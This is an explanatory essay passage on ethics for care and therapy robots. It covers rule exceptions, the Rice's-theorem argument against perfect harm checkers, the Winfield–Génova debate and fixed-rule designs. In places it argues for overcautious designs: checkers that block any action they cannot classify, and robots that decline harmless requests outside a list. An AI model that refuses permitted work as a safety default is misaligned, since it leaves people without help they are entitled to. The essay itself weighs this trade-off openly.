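| Risk to those who would have to wait | Largest share of them that participants would postpone, on average |
|---|---|
| Low | 50% |
| Medium | 35% |
| High | 22% |

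The benefit participants demanded did not change significantly with the risk. Even in the group with the lowest demands, participants on average wanted the celebrities to persuade at least a third of the doubters. Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that people do not simply maximise total benefit, but break a rule if the gain is large and nobody suffers much. However, the form accepted only numbers from 1 to 100, so participants could not answer that nobody should wait. The averages therefore probably overstate people's willingness to break the rule.

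The principle is sensible, but a robot would have to apply it with the perception described above. If the robot in the example with 1,000 moments broke a rule whenever its detector registered distress, 98 of the 114 exceptions would be mistakes. A nurse who breaks a rule has usually looked at the patient, spoken to colleagues and accepted responsibility for the result.

A safer design gives the robot mild ways to find out more before it breaks a rule. It could call the old man's name from the doorway and alert a carer if he does not answer. Ramanayake and colleagues also suggest treating a robot's repeated attempts to override its rules as a sign that the rules are incomplete. This works even if the robot is never allowed to override them, as long as the software logs each attempt and someone reads the log.

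Technical limits also have exceptions. A robot might be right to overheat a motor for two seconds to keep a patient from falling. But these exceptions mostly involve a few known quantities, and getting them wrong usually just damages a part.

### Can a program decide what is harmful?

Some writers go further and argue that checking for harm is impossible in principle. Génova and colleagues report such an argument by Alfonseca and co-workers, which relies on Rice's theorem. The theorem says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

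1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would ever harm someone.
2. Take any program P that only calculates. Write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, makes a robot hit the nearest person.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

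A perfect checker therefore cannot exist. Alfonseca and co-workers apply this result to a superintelligent machine and conclude that nobody could guarantee that it would both prevent others from doing harm and do none itself.

Turing's proof need not apply to a therapy robot, because the robot's checker only has to judge its next few actions, not every possible program. If the designers limit the prediction to ten seconds of simulated time, as in the e-puck experiments, the calculation always finishes. The checker may also block any action it cannot classify, since the proof rules out only a checker that is always right and still allows one that is sometimes too cautious.

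These workarounds have drawbacks. A time limit excludes harm that comes after it, which is the weakness that Génova's killer robot exploits. A finite system can also have far too many possible states to check one by one. A system with only 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰. A robot that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the general case, unless something stops those programs after a fixed time.

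The theorem also does not explain why ethical limits are harder to encode than technical ones, because it applies equally to both. No program can decide in general whether another program will ever bend a robot's elbow too far, but engineers don't need to predict this. They compare each command with the joint's range just before the motor moves, and cap it at the limit. The same method would work for harm if the robot could recognise a harmful action at the moment of acting. The obstacle is again the missing measurement, which better mathematics would not supply.

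### Should robots make ethical judgements at all?

Alan Winfield once wrote that robots cannot be ethical, but in *Ethical robots* (Robohub, 2013) he explains that he changed his mind, partly because his collaborator Michael Fisher kept arguing with him. He came to think that a consequence engine could make a robot "at least minimally ethical", and that engineers should try to build such robots because the alternative is to build amoral ones.

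The case for building in ethical reasoning is strongest when a robot is alone with someone. If an old woman walks towards an open cellar door, the robot will either intervene or not, and both have consequences. Designers who leave ethical reasoning out of the software are choosing for the robot to do nothing, which is not neutral. They also cannot write a rule for every danger in every home. Winfield expects that even a minimally ethical robot would increase its users' trust. He thinks the benefits far outweigh the risk that people will start to attribute rights or responsibilities to such robots.

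Génova and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that ethics includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, whereas a program begins with goals that somebody else has set. Before a program can apply any rule about harm, it has to recognise who deserves protection, predict what will happen and evaluate the result, and philosophers have not settled how to do these things reliably. They argue that learning from examples does not help, because copying the majority's choices does not teach a machine what is right. People may also rely on a robot's verdict as a moral judgement if it looks like one, although nobody can hold the robot responsible.

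The two sides disagree less than it seems. Génova and colleagues accept that some ethics can and should be built into machines, and Winfield admits that his robot would probably not satisfy a moral philosopher. A robot can stand between a person and a cellar door without understanding the value of life. The objection is much stronger against a robot that decides by itself whether to report a child's secret, because there the facts are uncertain, the values conflict and a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

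Examples such as the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it to kill one, make the dispute look more dramatic than it is. DREAM's contributors, following the engineer Noah Goodall, object that such dilemmas assume perfect perception, known consequences and only two options. A real robot has noisy sensors and many options, often including slowing down or fetching someone.

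This suggests that a robot should act on its own judgement when waiting would be dangerous, the harm is physical and hardly anyone would dispute the right response, and that it should ask a person when there is time and reasonable people might disagree. The robot that dithered between two people heading for danger is a borderline case, since people disagree about whom to save but agree that it should save someone.

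### Good enough for one narrow use

According to the white paper, fixed rules could give a robot "sufficient" ethical behaviour for selected applications if designers prepared a response to each situation likely to arise. The robot would act without understanding why the response is right, just as a chatbot can hold a conversation by matching inputs to stored replies.

Applied to the three situations, this approach might produce the following behaviour in a therapy robot:

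- **Harmful request.** The robot accepts only requests for games and exercises on a list. It politely declines everything else, so it does not need to recognise every harmful request.
- **Exposure therapy.** Only the therapist can start a step, and the robot follows the agreed time limit, fear ratings and stop word.
- **A child's secret.** The robot never promises secrecy. At the start of each session it tells the child, in simple words, which adult will hear about anything worrying. If it is unsure whether something is worrying, it refers the matter to that adult and to nobody else.

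Each response either replaces a judgement the robot cannot make with a condition it can check, or leaves the judgement to a person. This makes the robot less capable, because it will decline some harmless requests and some children will keep quiet, knowing an adult may hear. A robot that promised secrecy might learn more, but it would be deceiving the child.

Under the white paper's standard, the robot's behaviour should look ethical to an outside observer. That is too weak on its own, because an observer in the room cannot see where the robot sends its recordings, and a child who gives in quietly looks cooperative. The people responsible for the therapy would need to test the robot on difficult cases they chose beforehand, and inspect its logs as well as its behaviour.

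"Narrow" has to mean one setting and one group of people as well as one kind of robot. Moving the same robot from a clinic to a child's bedroom would change who can answer its questions, who might overhear and which secrets it is likely to hear. The designers would have to go through the three situations again, and might find that the robot has nobody to refer a question to in a bedroom at night.
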